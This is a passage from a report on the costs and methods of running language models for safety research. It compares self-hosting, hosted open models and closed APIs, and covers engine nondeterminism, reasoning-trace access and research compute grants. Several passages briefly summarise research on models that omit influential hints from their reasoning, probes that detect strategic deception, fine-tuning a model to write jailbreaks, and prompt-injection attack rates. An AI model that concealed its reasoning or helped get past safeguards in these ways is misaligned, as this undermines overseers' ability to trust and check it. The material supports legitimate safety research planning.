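Deleting part of the cache could offset some of the cost of long traces. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps the prompt and deletes other tokens at random. In vLLM, with outputs of 32,000 tokens, it ran 32% to 43% faster than the most accurate rival method because it has no scores to compute. However, keeping only about a quarter of the cache lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on recent AIME problems from 71.5% to 66.4%, which is a serious drawback for a group studying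 ordinary model behaviour. Even doubling the throughput would only reduce the price to $1.46 per million tokens.

**API price.** In June, V4 Flash output cost $0.28 per million tokens, and an H200 at $5.40 an hour would have needed to generate 5,357 tokens per second to match that price. At the late-August peak price of $1.32, it would have needed 1,136. Measured speeds were below both thresholds. The price of V4.1 Flash would have to rise to five times its current level before even a clean run on a rented H200 cost less, and to nine times before a first project did with staff time included.

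### Why published break-even points disagree

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many months an owned machine takes to pay for itself. The local cost is the price of the GPUs plus electricity for eight hours a day, 20 days a month. The paper assumes the machine runs at full speed throughout those hours, and compares its cost with the price of the same number of tokens from a closed API, one-third of them input and two-thirds output.

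| Open model | GPUs assumed | Assumed tokens per second | Months to match GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | one RTX 5090, $2,000 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | one A100, $15,000 | 190 | 17.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | sixteen A100s, $240,000 | 800 | 69.3 |

Patil objects that the method assumes full utilisation and that the accompanying calculator has no setting to change this. The assumption greatly affects the payback time. Pan and colleagues suggest that owning large models suits organisations that use at least 50 million tokens a month. But the Kimi-K2 machine pays off in 69 months only if it produces 507 million tokens a month, and at 50 million the same formula gives nearly 60 years.

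The estimates also count only the GPUs as hardware, without the rest of the server, and exclude staff costs, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work. Their monthly capacities imply 176 working hours instead of the stated 160. EXAONE's 8-bit weights take 32 gigabytes, which would fill an RTX 5090's memory before it stored any cache, so the fastest payback in the table is for a machine that couldn't run the model at 8-bit precision.

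The throughput figures are too low for a machine that batches its requests, at least with short outputs, and this error makes self-hosting look more expensive than it is. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) also criticise the figures as theoretical in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*.

The choice of API matters even more than the hardware assumptions. Pan's method compares open models only with closed ones, at 2025 prices such as $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-5 with V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices raises EXAONE's payback period from 2.3 months to about four years, even assuming full utilisation and no staff costs.

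Patil compares costs at different request rates instead of giving a single break-even point. At one request per second, 16-bit Mixtral on two H100s costs $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $15. At five requests per second, Mixtral's cost falls to $3.16. Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 is cheaper than all three closed APIs in the comparison at one request per second, but only if someone else pays for the server's second GPU. A group renting the whole server would pay about $15.20 per million, more than the two cheaper APIs, Gemini 3.1 Pro at $12 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $15.

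This corrects the utilisation error but still compares small open models with much stronger closed ones. It also leaves out batch discounts and cheaper cached input, as Patil acknowledges. Llama would need between 10 and 25 requests per second, each with 256 output tokens, to break even with an API price of $0.60 per million tokens. Long traces would raise that threshold further.

Olympio and colleagues make the same comparison in tokens per month. Their A100 costs $3.07 an hour, or about $2,241 a month, so it would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to match an API price of $0.60 per million tokens. They estimate that the card can process 288 million tokens a month at 70% utilisation, and conclude that one GPU can't match the API's price.

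That capacity implies a top speed of about 157 tokens per second, but they measured 21 to 26 tokens per second for each of 200 simultaneous users, or more than 4,000 in total. At 70% utilisation, 4,000 tokens per second would be over 7 billion a month, about twice the break-even volume. The per-user speeds leave out time spent waiting and processing prompts, so the true total is lower, but it would have to be less than half as high for their conclusion to hold. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and wrote 512 tokens per request, so neither the implied nor the measured speed applies to long reasoning traces.

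Knoop and Holtmann, who studied consumer GPUs, report the most favourable result for self-hosting. They ran four models on RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090 cards, across 79 combinations of model, precision, context length and load. According to the abstract, self-hosting costs $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, 40 to 200 times less than budget APIs, and the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day.

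The headline cost covers electricity alone. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that the cards add $0.01 to $0.05 per million tokens over two years, but this assumes heavy use. Even at $0.05 per million, a $2,000 card would have to produce 40 billion tokens, or 634 per second nonstop for two years. A four-month payback at 30 million tokens a day, or about 350 per second nonstop, would become ten years at one million a day. The tests also capped outputs at 256 or 512 tokens and turned off reasoning in Qwen3-8B, so they are good evidence that consumer cards can serve short requests cheaply but weak evidence about long reasoning traces.

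Volume also explains the extreme savings that companies report. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a closed API and $200,000 on self-hosted hardware. The assistant handles on the order of 10 million turns a year, with up to three calls per turn, each containing about 8,000 prompt tokens and 200 output tokens. The estimate leaves out engineering labour, which probably wouldn't close the $5.8 million gap. But at exactly 10 million turns, the API cost works out to at least $24 per million tokens, which is very high for a job that is almost all input, so either the volume is several times larger or the API estimate is too high.

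At the other extreme, *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) modelled teams that investigate security alerts. At typical alert volumes, self-hosted GPUs cost more than the staff time saved by the language model was worth. The paper addresses a different question, whether to use a language model at all, but the GPUs were uneconomical for the same reason: their cost was fixed and they were used too little.

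AIBrix includes utilisation in its cost formula and compares self-hosting with both kinds of API. In June 2026, it measured about 10,300 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-27B on an H100 renting for $3.29 an hour. Self-hosting became cheaper than Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed budget model, at about 10% utilisation, but only matched the cost of DeepSeek V4 Flash even at full utilisation.

The example behind those results extracts data from 20,000 documents, with 800 input tokens and 150 output tokens per request. The 10,300 figure includes both input and output, so the GPU produced only about 1,630 output tokens per second. AIBrix puts the cost at $1.70 self-hosted, $16 with Haiku and $1.50 with V4 Flash. The Haiku figure reflects a half-price batch discount. The V4 Flash figure is also about half the $3.08 that June's listed prices give. At the full price, self-hosting would have been clearly cheaper,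 so the reported tie goes against AIBrix's interest as a developer of self-hosting software.

Prices have since moved in favour of self-hosting for this kind of job. The job takes an H100 about 31 minutes, which costs between $1.51 and $2.31 at late-2026 rental prices. The same job would cost $4.20 off-peak and $8.40 at peak on the V4.1 Flash API, so renting the H100 now breaks even with the off-peak price at 36% to 55% utilisation. But Doubleword's 24-hour batch service, running the older V4 Flash, would do the same work for $1.07.

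None of these costs include staff time. Self-hosting saved about $14 per run compared with Haiku. If a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, a group would have to run the job about 170 times to recover the cost of 40 hours of setup.

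## How the choice changes what a study can measure

A cheap trace doesn't help if it lacks the data a study needs. Closed APIs hide the model's reasoning, and hosts of open models don't give access to the models' internal computations. Self-hosting gives access to both, but the group then has to manage settings that can change its results.

### What each kind of access returns

| | Self-hosted open model | Open model through a host | Closed API (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
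|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Full | Usually full | Summary or nothing |
| Token probabilities | Every token | Depends on the host | At most for the visible answer |
| Internal activations | Yes | No | No |
| Editing or prefilling a trace | Yes | Depends on the host | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Through separate training services | Only if the company sells it |

The last column reflects the two companies' documentation in late November 2026. OpenAI does not return raw reasoning. Customers can ask for a summary, but OpenAI may first require their organisation to be verified for its latest models. Anthropic does not return the raw trace under any setting, according to the *Thinking* page of its API documentation. Customers can get summaries written by a different model, but for newer Claude models they have to ask for them.

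Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking to outside researchers, but Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic needed full traces for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and, where a hint changed the answer, checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. An outside group could have run the same test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but can't run it on Claude Opus 5.5.

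Summaries are a poor substitute for full reasoning traces in a study of how often a model mentions a hint. If 40% of traces mention the hint and the summariser keeps that detail in three quarters of them, the group will measure 30%. It cannot correct the figure because it never sees what the summariser dropped.

Developers of open models have little reason to hide the reasoning trace, since anyone can run the weights and read it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the raw reasoning of its open-weight models as meant for analysis and safety research. A host or router may still omit the trace from its responses. Vercel, which runs a router, warns that switching reasoning on doesn't guarantee visible reasoning text. A few test requests before a large job will show whether the trace is returned.

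Token probabilities show how close a model came to writing something else. They are most useful for studying rare events. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its answer with a particular word, a group can read that chance from a single response. Without probabilities, it would need about 10,000 responses to see the word once. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) checked whether different inference engines assign the same token probabilities to the same text. It also compared the model's internal numbers layer by layer, which is possible only on a machine the researcher controls.

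Those internal numbers, called activations, are the input to probes, small classifiers that try to detect a property such as deception. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). A group can generate the traces in vLLM first, then record activations by running the finished text through the model once in prefill. At the earlier estimate of 1.8 GPU-seconds for a median olympiad trace in Qwen3-32B, this pass would take about 25 GPU-hours for all 50,000 traces in the reference job, compared with 461 to generate them. The traces could also come from a host, if the group can load the same weights itself.

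Some experiments change a reasoning trace and measure the effect. To find which sentences in a trace influenced the final answer, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning from individual sentences and measured how the answer shifted (*Thought Anchors*, 2025). Current closed models don't allow this. Anthropic rejects requests that supply the start of a response (a prefill) on Claude 4.6 and later models, and researchers can't edit a thinking block in the latest response.

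Both companies also restrict changes to earlier parts of a conversation, which affects studies of agents. If a group rewrites a tool result to see whether the agent notices, OpenAI's API removes the reasoning that follows the edit, from GPT-6.2 on. The group is then testing an agent that has lost part of its earlier thinking. OpenAI notes the removal in the response, and a script should check for it. On recent Claude models, the same edit can make the request fail.

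Research groups can sometimes fine-tune a model without hosting it themselves. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) used Tinker, a paid service from Thinking Machines Lab, to train Qwen3.5-9B to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The study served its two target models in vLLM. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, which the study also used as its judge through OpenRouter.

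### The same weights on different engines

Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines, with Hugging Face's Transformers as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and H100 GPU the same. They also sent one request at a time and always took the most likely token (temperature zero). These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and hard science questions (GPQA):

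| Engine | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.47% | 33.33% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 33.84% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 31.31% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 31.82% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 35.86% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 27.27% |

The GSM8K scores span 16.6 points, but hidden defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama, a tool for running models on personal computers, penalised the model for reusing words, which reasoning constantly requires. It also added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, even in its raw mode. Turning off the penalty raised its score by 11.67 points, and removing the token raised it by 7.35. LMDeploy added the same token, and removing it raised the score to 78.24%, the same as SGLang's. The other four engines scored within a quarter of a point of each other.

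The GPQA differences are harder to explain. Without Ollama, the scores still span 4.55 points, or nine of the 198 questions, and LMDeploy ranks first instead of last. After aligning the defaults, Pape and colleagues found no single optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. Small rounding differences built up through the layers until the model produced a different word.

Inference engines can also produce similar scores with very different traces. Ollama and Transformers gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, and on GPQA Ollama's outputs were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter. A group studying the Ollama traces would have drawn conclusions from reasoning that the engine had cut short.

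Safety results also varied by engine. On JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate against the distilled Qwen model varied by 8.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all attacks on every engine. The search for causes covered only GSM8K and GPQA, so Ollama's default settings may account for some of the 8.9 points. Even so, researchers who test one model in Ollama and another in vLLM could mistake a difference between engines for a difference in safety between the models.

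Readers often can't check a paper for this problem. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 without a link to code, only 36% named the engine. In addition, 1,778 of the 5,638 GitHub repositories with code didn't specify the software versions needed to run it.

Length limits can change a score far more than the engine does. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K questions with different caps on the length of its output:

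| Cap in tokens | Accuracy | Outputs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The full 93-point range is artificial because it includes a cap of eight tokens, which nobody would set for arithmetic. The 256-token row shows a more realistic risk, because its score of 52% could be mistaken for the model's actual ability. With reasoning switched on, the score under the same cap was 8.4%, because the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning. A host's limit, such as Telnyx's cap on V4.1 Flash, can lower scores in the same way by cutting off long reasoning traces.

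Verma also scored one fixed set of outputs with three rules for finding the final answer, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. A safety group that uses a keyword search or a judge model to flag traces faces the same problem whether the traces come from a self-hosted model or an API, so it should check a sample by hand.

### Why one server can give different answers

A temperature of zero removes deliberate randomness, but the arithmetic can still vary. Computers round each result, so the order of additions matters. In 16-bit floating point, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, because numbers of that size go up in steps of two, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a difference like this can change which one the model picks, and every later word is then based on a different text.

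Several ordinary features of an engine change the order:

- **Batch composition.** The GPU may split up its sums differently when other requests join the batch. In Verma's tests of one prompt in five batch settings, the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 3.8 different completions. Qwen3-8B produced one in those tests but had produced two in an earlier run.
- **Attention code.** Switching from one attention library (FlashAttention) to another (FlashInfer) changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts on three models. Repeating a run with the same library changed less than 1%.
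- **Prefix caching.** Turning it on changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts.

Precision matters as well, because fewer bits mean coarser rounding and more near-ties.

These percentages come from short outputs and would be much higher for long traces. The Qwen3-8B answers in the attention test probably averaged about 290 tokens, and 45% of them were unchanged after the switch. If the risk of diverging were the same at every token, the chance of a 17,000-token trace staying unchanged would be 0.45^59, which is effectively zero. The risk surely varies from token to token, but a group should expect nearly every long trace to change when it updates its engine.

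Average results are much more stable than individual traces. When Verma turned prefix caching on for GSM8K, 34% to 47% of the texts changed, but accuracy moved by less than one percentage point on all three models. About 1% to 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. There was no equivalent repeated test for batching or attention code.

Scores can vary more between runs on harder tasks. Pape and colleagues ran the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Thinking model on GPQA twelve times in vLLM, again at temperature zero with one request at a time. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.56 points. Transformers and SGLang gave the same score every time.

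### Restoring repeatability

| Step | What it removes | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the engine version, attention library and GPU type | Changes between runs months apart | Little or none |
| Turn off prefix caching | Differences due to what is already in the cache | Little for the reference job, several-fold when prompts share a long text |
| Turn off CUDA graphs, which replay recorded GPU operations | A further source of variation | 38% lower throughput in one Qwen3-8B test |
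| Use batch-invariant code | Differences due to other requests in the batch | 62% more time in one Qwen3-8B test |
| Send one request at a time | The same | Up to 127 times the cost per token |

The prefix-caching, CUDA-graph and one-at-a-time figures come from Verma. The batch-invariant figure comes from Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which describes GPU code rewritten to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A job that took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM took 42 seconds with the best version of this code, and a thousand runs of one prompt gave identical outputs. vLLM and SGLang have since added modes based on this idea.

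At those rates, either turning off CUDA graphs or using batch-invariant code would raise the rent for the reference job from $2,489 to about $4,000. Both tests used a small model, so the slowdown for Qwen3-32B could differ. Sending one request at a time is not feasible, because the job would take 139 days even at an H200's theoretical limit of 71 tokens per second.

Most studies don't need exact repeats. A group estimating how often a behaviour occurs needs a rate that is stable across runs, so it does better to spend its money on more samples. Exact replay matters for tracing a bug or rerunning a remarkable trace. A group can keep the cost of replay low by saving every trace and using the slower mode only for the few it wants to replay. It should also record the model file, engine version, precision, prompt template, sampling settings and GPU.

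Closed APIs offer much less control. Current Claude models accept only the default temperature, according to Anthropic, so a group can't request the most likely token at each step. It has to draw repeated samples and report the spread.

### What a host may change

A host can quantise an open model to serve more customers per GPU. Customers see the model's name and price but may not see its precision. The incentive to do this is weaker for models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developer already stores most of the weights in 4 bits, and stronger for a 16-bit model such as Qwen3-32B. Pape and colleagues left hosted services out of their experiment because a company can change the engine, model revision, batching or hardware without notice.

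A group can check a hosted model by comparing it with a copy the group runs itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in a rate near 50%, it needs about 1,600 traces from each. At $0.60 per million tokens, 1,600 traces of 17,000 tokens cost about $16. If the host returns token probabilities, comparing them on a few hundred fixed passages is a more sensitive test. Most of the engines in Pape and colleagues' experiment matched the reference to within about 0.01 in log-probability, or roughly 1% in probability, although reasoning models differed more. A much larger gap would suggest that the host uses a different precision or prompt template.

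Routers add another unknown because they can send successive requests to different hosts. This switching probably explains the November price changes on OpenRouter. If a group tests one prompt on Monday and another on Friday, any difference in the results may come from a change of host. Pape and colleagues recommend recording which provider handled each request and whether the router was allowed to fall back on another.

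### Updates and retired models

DeepSeek says its October update to V4.1 Flash shortened responses. That change could have distorted any study of trace length running at the time. A group can avoid this problem by using a dated model version, if the seller offers one. If not, it can rerun a small fixed set of prompts every week and look for a shift in the responses.

Smaller changes can also spoil data. From 27 March, OpenAI's API returned empty reasoning summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini when customers chose the "concise" setting, according to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Someone who replied to the thread reproduced the fault. A script that saved every response without checking it would have recorded blanks, so scripts should stop when a required field is empty.

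Retiring a closed model does more lasting damage to studies of it. Anthropic's November table of models and thinking settings omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lists nothing older than the 4.5 generation. If customers can no longer use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the hint experiment on it. Researchers can still repeat the DeepSeek-R1 half of the experiment because that model's weights are public.

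Open weights also make it matter less when a seller drops a model. For example, other hosts kept selling V4 Flash after DeepSeek dropped it. A group that depends on a model should keep its own copy, ideally on a disk in the office, in case the download disappears.

### Usage terms and private data

Safety research often looks like misuse, so an API company's automated systems may block the thousands of harmful requests a jailbreak study sends, or suspend the account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have also long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a group that wants to train a monitor on GPT or Claude outputs should get written permission first. Some restrictions apply directly to reasoning research. For example, on several recent models, Anthropic may refuse a prompt that tries to get the model to include its internal reasoning in its answer, and labels the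 refusal "reasoning_extraction".

These refusals can bias results as well as delay them. If a filter blocks the most harmful 10% of prompts, how safe the system looks will depend on whether the group counts those prompts as refusals. A study should report blocked prompts separately from the model's own refusals, because the filter and the model are different safeguards. A self-hosted open model has no outside filter, although the licence and any GPU provider's terms still apply.

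Private data can rule out an API. An ethics board or a contract may require interview transcripts, medical records and unpublished descriptions of security flaws to stay inside the institution. Unpublished test questions also need protection, because they lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. A closed model isn't always excluded, since OpenAI has a Zero Data Retention option and AWS has prepared documentation for Claude in its European Sovereign Cloud, but both routes still send the data to a company.

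Renting GPUs doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the prompts sit on a cloud company's server. If data must stay on the premises, only an owned machine or the institution's own cluster will do. If the rules allow an approved processor, a rented server in the right country may qualify, and a group should ask its data-protection office before comparing prices.

### Models that only an API can reach

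Millions of people use Claude and GPT, and the companies behind them train them, filter them and connect them to tools in ways that outsiders can't reproduce. A failure found in GLM or Qwen may be absent from Claude or GPT, and vice versa. Even if open models trail closed ones by only two to five months, as Hugging Face estimates, a new behaviour would probably appear first in a closed model.

Many safety questions can be studied using only what an API returns. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested attacks on several models, including GPT-5.4-mini, which required only their answers, not their reasoning. When the study replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini through OpenAI's newer API with medium reasoning effort, the success rate fell substantially, though not to zero. Reasoning effort is the likely cause, but the API changed at the same time,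 and the attacks had been written for the original settings. A claim about a deployed model should therefore name the API and the effort level as well as the model.

Closed APIs also give some indirect evidence about reasoning. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens in each response, so researchers can measure whether a dangerous request makes the model think longer. They can also log every tool call an agent makes and compare those actions with the summary of its reasoning. If the two conflict, researchers can't tell whether the reasoning itself or the summariser left out or misdescribed the action.

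## Which option suits which safety research group

Many academic and nonprofit safety groups don't pay full price for compute. AI companies give them API credits, and governments, charities and universities lend them GPUs or run open-weight models for them. These offers can change which option is cheapest, but most come with a wait, a size limit or a condition on the research.

### API credits

According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), Anthropic gives $1,000 in API credits to researchers working on safety and alignment topics it considers high priority, and rarely approves more. Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month and don't reply to people they turn down. Thousands of applications can arrive in a week, so a group shouldn't budget for the credits until it has them.

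OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, to researchers at universities, nonprofits and other research organisations. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff review applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks. A startup directory's page, *OpenAI for Startups*, said in September 2026 that the programme had closed. This is probably a mistake, because OpenAI's FAQ describes the programme as running, as did R&D World in July, but a group should check that the application form still works.

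GPT-5.6 Sol costs $20 per million output tokens, so $1,000 in OpenAI credits buys about 2,900 traces of 17,000 tokens each, or 6% of the reference job. In cash, $1,000 would cover the whole job on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but a group can't spend OpenAI credits there.

Anthropic also sells access to some retired models in special cases, through a separate form and at standard prices. A group that wants to repeat the hint experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet should ask whether that model is one of them.

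### GPUs on shared clusters

In the United States, the main public source of computing resources is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. The pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, according to the US National Science Foundation. US-based academic and nonprofit groups can apply. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,360 H100 and similar GPUs at five publicly funded centres, plus several hundred older A100s. Anthropic and OpenAI are also providers, so a group can request API access in the same proposal.

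A research proposal is less than three pages long, and reviewers read new ones about once a month. Applicants hear back within three months, and successful applicants then spend one to three weeks getting set up. They have 12 months to use the award and must make their results openly available. A group that expects to produce working jailbreaks or other hazardous material should ask before applying whether this requirement covers that material.

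NAIRR's start-up projects are faster. Reviewers answer within two weeks, and the group gets one resource for up to three months. That is long enough to measure throughput, and the measurements also help with the full proposal, where Dahan and colleagues advise applicants to show the calculation behind their request. Safety research fits the programme's aims, which include interpretability, security and trust. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) reports that a University of Utah project on detecting misalignment in language models already has an allocation.

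The British equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists two open routes to them. The Gateway route gives researchers at universities, companies and other UK organisations up to 10,000 GPU-hours, but no money. The *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* page from UKRI, the national research funder, gives the wait as about a month. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and chooses partly at random, with priority for first-time users, so a good proposal can still be rejected.

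Ten thousand GPU-hours would cover the reference job about 21 times at the speed Shi and colleagues measured on H200s. But the group has to use them within three months, which means running between four and five GPUs day and night. A group that plans one large run followed by a long period of analysis would waste most of the award.

The Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized UK organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. A third route offered projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, but the UK government page's change log shows it closed on 17 July 2026. It favoured AI for science, so it would have suited few safety groups.

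The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a free cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for safety research. It accepts new outside applications only from researchers with an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Students can't apply alone because the principal investigator must contact CAIS, according to its *Getting Started* guide. Some other philanthropic funders pay for compute through ordinary research grants, so the group can choose between GPUs and an API.

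| Programme | Size | Wait | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic credits | $1,000 | Monthly review | Safety topic that Anthropic favours |
| OpenAI credits | Up to $1,000 | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks | Research organisation or nonprofit |
| NAIRR research | Set by the proposal | Up to 3 months, then 1–3 weeks | Based in the US, open results |
| NAIRR start-up | One resource, up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks | Based in the US |
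| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | About 1 month | Based in the UK, use within 3 months |
| AIRR Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | – | Small or medium-sized UK organisation |
| CAIS cluster | Shared use of 256 A100s | – | Schmidt Sciences safety grant |

### Open models that another institution runs

Some universities and public networks run open-weight models and give their researchers free API access. The University of Tartu in Estonia serves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, according to its *OpenAI-compatible LLM API with access to chat, transcription, and embedding models*. Clemson University (2026) sets no quota on its service. When the hardware is full, the service queues requests and ranks them by how much each user has sent recently.

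These services suit pilots and small studies better than bulk work. The *Fair Use Policy* of the National Research Platform, a US network of shared research computers, limits each user to between two and 16 simultaneous requests, depending on the model. If each request received a token every 38 milliseconds, as in the olympiad test, the reference job would take 23 days with 16 simultaneous requests and about six months with two. The policy advises heavier users to run their own models. Aalto University's *Local LLM web APIs* page likewise recommends its service for light use and not as a replacement for batch jobs.

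Unlike most hosts, the National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers access to a model's activations. This NSF-funded project, led from Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models for interpretability research. Researchers write experiments with its Python library, NNsight, which sends the instructions to the server. The server reads or changes the chosen activations while the model runs, then returns the requested values. The project chooses which large models to keep loaded, so a group should check that list before designing a study around one.

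### How funding rules tilt the choice

A group with a free allocation pays nothing for an extra GPU-hour, but it still spends staff time and has to wait for GPUs. Clusters usually run jobs through a scheduler, which starts a job when enough GPUs are free and stops it at a fixed time limit, often a day or two. The reference job needs 58 hours on eight H200s, so it might have to run in two or three pieces. Splitting it is easy if the script saves each trace as it finishes.

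Grants create a subtler difference through overhead, the percentage a US university adds to a project's costs to pay for buildings and administration. Under the Uniform Guidance, the rules for US federal grants, overhead applies to salaries, supplies and services but not to equipment. Since October 2024, equipment has generally meant an item that lasts over a year and costs at least $10,000, though a university may set a lower threshold. An eight-GPU server counts as equipment. A $6,000 workstation often incurs overhead, which at a 55% rate would raise its cost to the grant to $9,300.

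API fees and cloud GPUs usually count as services, which are subject to overhead. The Uniform Guidance exempts "rental costs" from overhead, but universities rarely apply that exemption to cloud computing. Some waive the overhead on cloud computing under their own policies, so a group should ask its grants office before it writes the budget.

Take the eight-GPU H100 server from the earlier example, at $300,000 over five years, and a university that charges 55%. The example assumes that hosting and electricity carry overhead and the purchase does not:

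| | Without overhead | With 55% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Rented H100, per hour | $2.95 | $4.57 |
| Owned H100 in use 20% of the time, per hour | $6.17 | $7.21 |
| Owned H100 in use 80% of the time, per hour | $1.65 | $1.97 |
| Use at which owning becomes cheaper | 43% | 32% |

Overhead therefore favours buying a server over renting one, but it doesn't change the choice between renting and using an API, because it raises both bills by the same percentage. Overhead rates vary widely, so a group should use the rate in its own award. A nonprofit without a negotiated rate can charge up to 15% on a federal grant, which puts the threshold at 39%. Private foundations set their own limits, and in 2025 several federal agencies tried to cap universities' rates at 15%.

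In Britain, universities can take a Gateway award without contributing any money, but nonprofits and companies have to pay part of the project's cost. For a small organisation doing what UKRI classes as industrial research, the free compute can make up at most 70% of eligible costs. If UKRI valued a GPU-hour at £2.50, a full award would be worth £25,000, and the organisation would have to cover about £10,700 of other eligible costs, such as software development or staff training. For experimental development, which is closer to building a product, the limit is 45%, so the organisation would have to cover about £30,600.

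### A small evaluation of frontier models

Suppose a group tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on 500 scenarios, with ten responses per scenario and 3,000 output tokens per response. Each model would produce 15 million output tokens, which would cost $300, $150 and $375 respectively. The companies' own APIs are the only practical choice, and one grant of credits from each company would cover the study.

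The choice depends on how many responses a group needs. At 6 cents each, 40,000 responses from Sol would cost as much as the 40 hours of staff time that a first self-hosted job takes. A group that needs more than that should consider whether it could use an open-weight model for part of the question, such as finding which prompts are worth testing.

A group's need to use harmful prompts could also reverse the choice. Receiving Anthropic's credits doesn't exempt a group from its usage policy, and its staff act when the share of prompts that break the rules passes a threshold. Anthropic may exempt people who already work closely with one of its employees. Other jailbreak researchers can apply to the company's bug bounty programme or develop their attacks on an open-weight model first.

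### Bulk sampling of full traces

Groups that study monitoring need complete reasoning traces, and therefore an open-weight model, but they rarely need their own GPUs. Including repeated work, the reference job costs $617 through DeepSeek's API and $5,614 as a first self-hosted project with Qwen3-32B. A group that has never run a server should buy the traces if the API charges less than about $5.50 per million output tokens.

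Self-hosting is the better option if no host sells access to the model, for example because the group trained it. It is also better if the study needs token probabilities that hosts don't return, or if the prompts must stay on the premises.

A large free allocation can also make self-hosting cheaper than the API. The 21 reference jobs that fit in a Gateway award would cost about $10,800 at DeepSeek's off-peak price, equal to 180 hours of staff time at $60 an hour. The allocation is cheaper if applying for it, setting up and running the jobs takes less time than that. For a single job, the break-even point is about ten hours, and the application alone could take much of that.

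### Interpretability on activations

Here the group needs GPUs it controls, and the choice depends on how much memory the model's weights take up. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on one 80-gigabyte card, so a rented GPU or a university cluster is enough. For a model that needs a whole node, the National Deep Inference Fabric may be the better choice if it hosts that model and the experiments are short. Long experiments on a large model need a cluster allocation.

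The group can still buy the traces from a host and use its own GPUs only to record the activations. For the reference job with Qwen3-32B, that would cost about $135 at $5.40 per GPU-hour.

Storage can cost more than the computation. If the probe only needs an average over each trace, the group can compute that average while the model runs and store half a gigabyte per layer instead of 8.7 terabytes.

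### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

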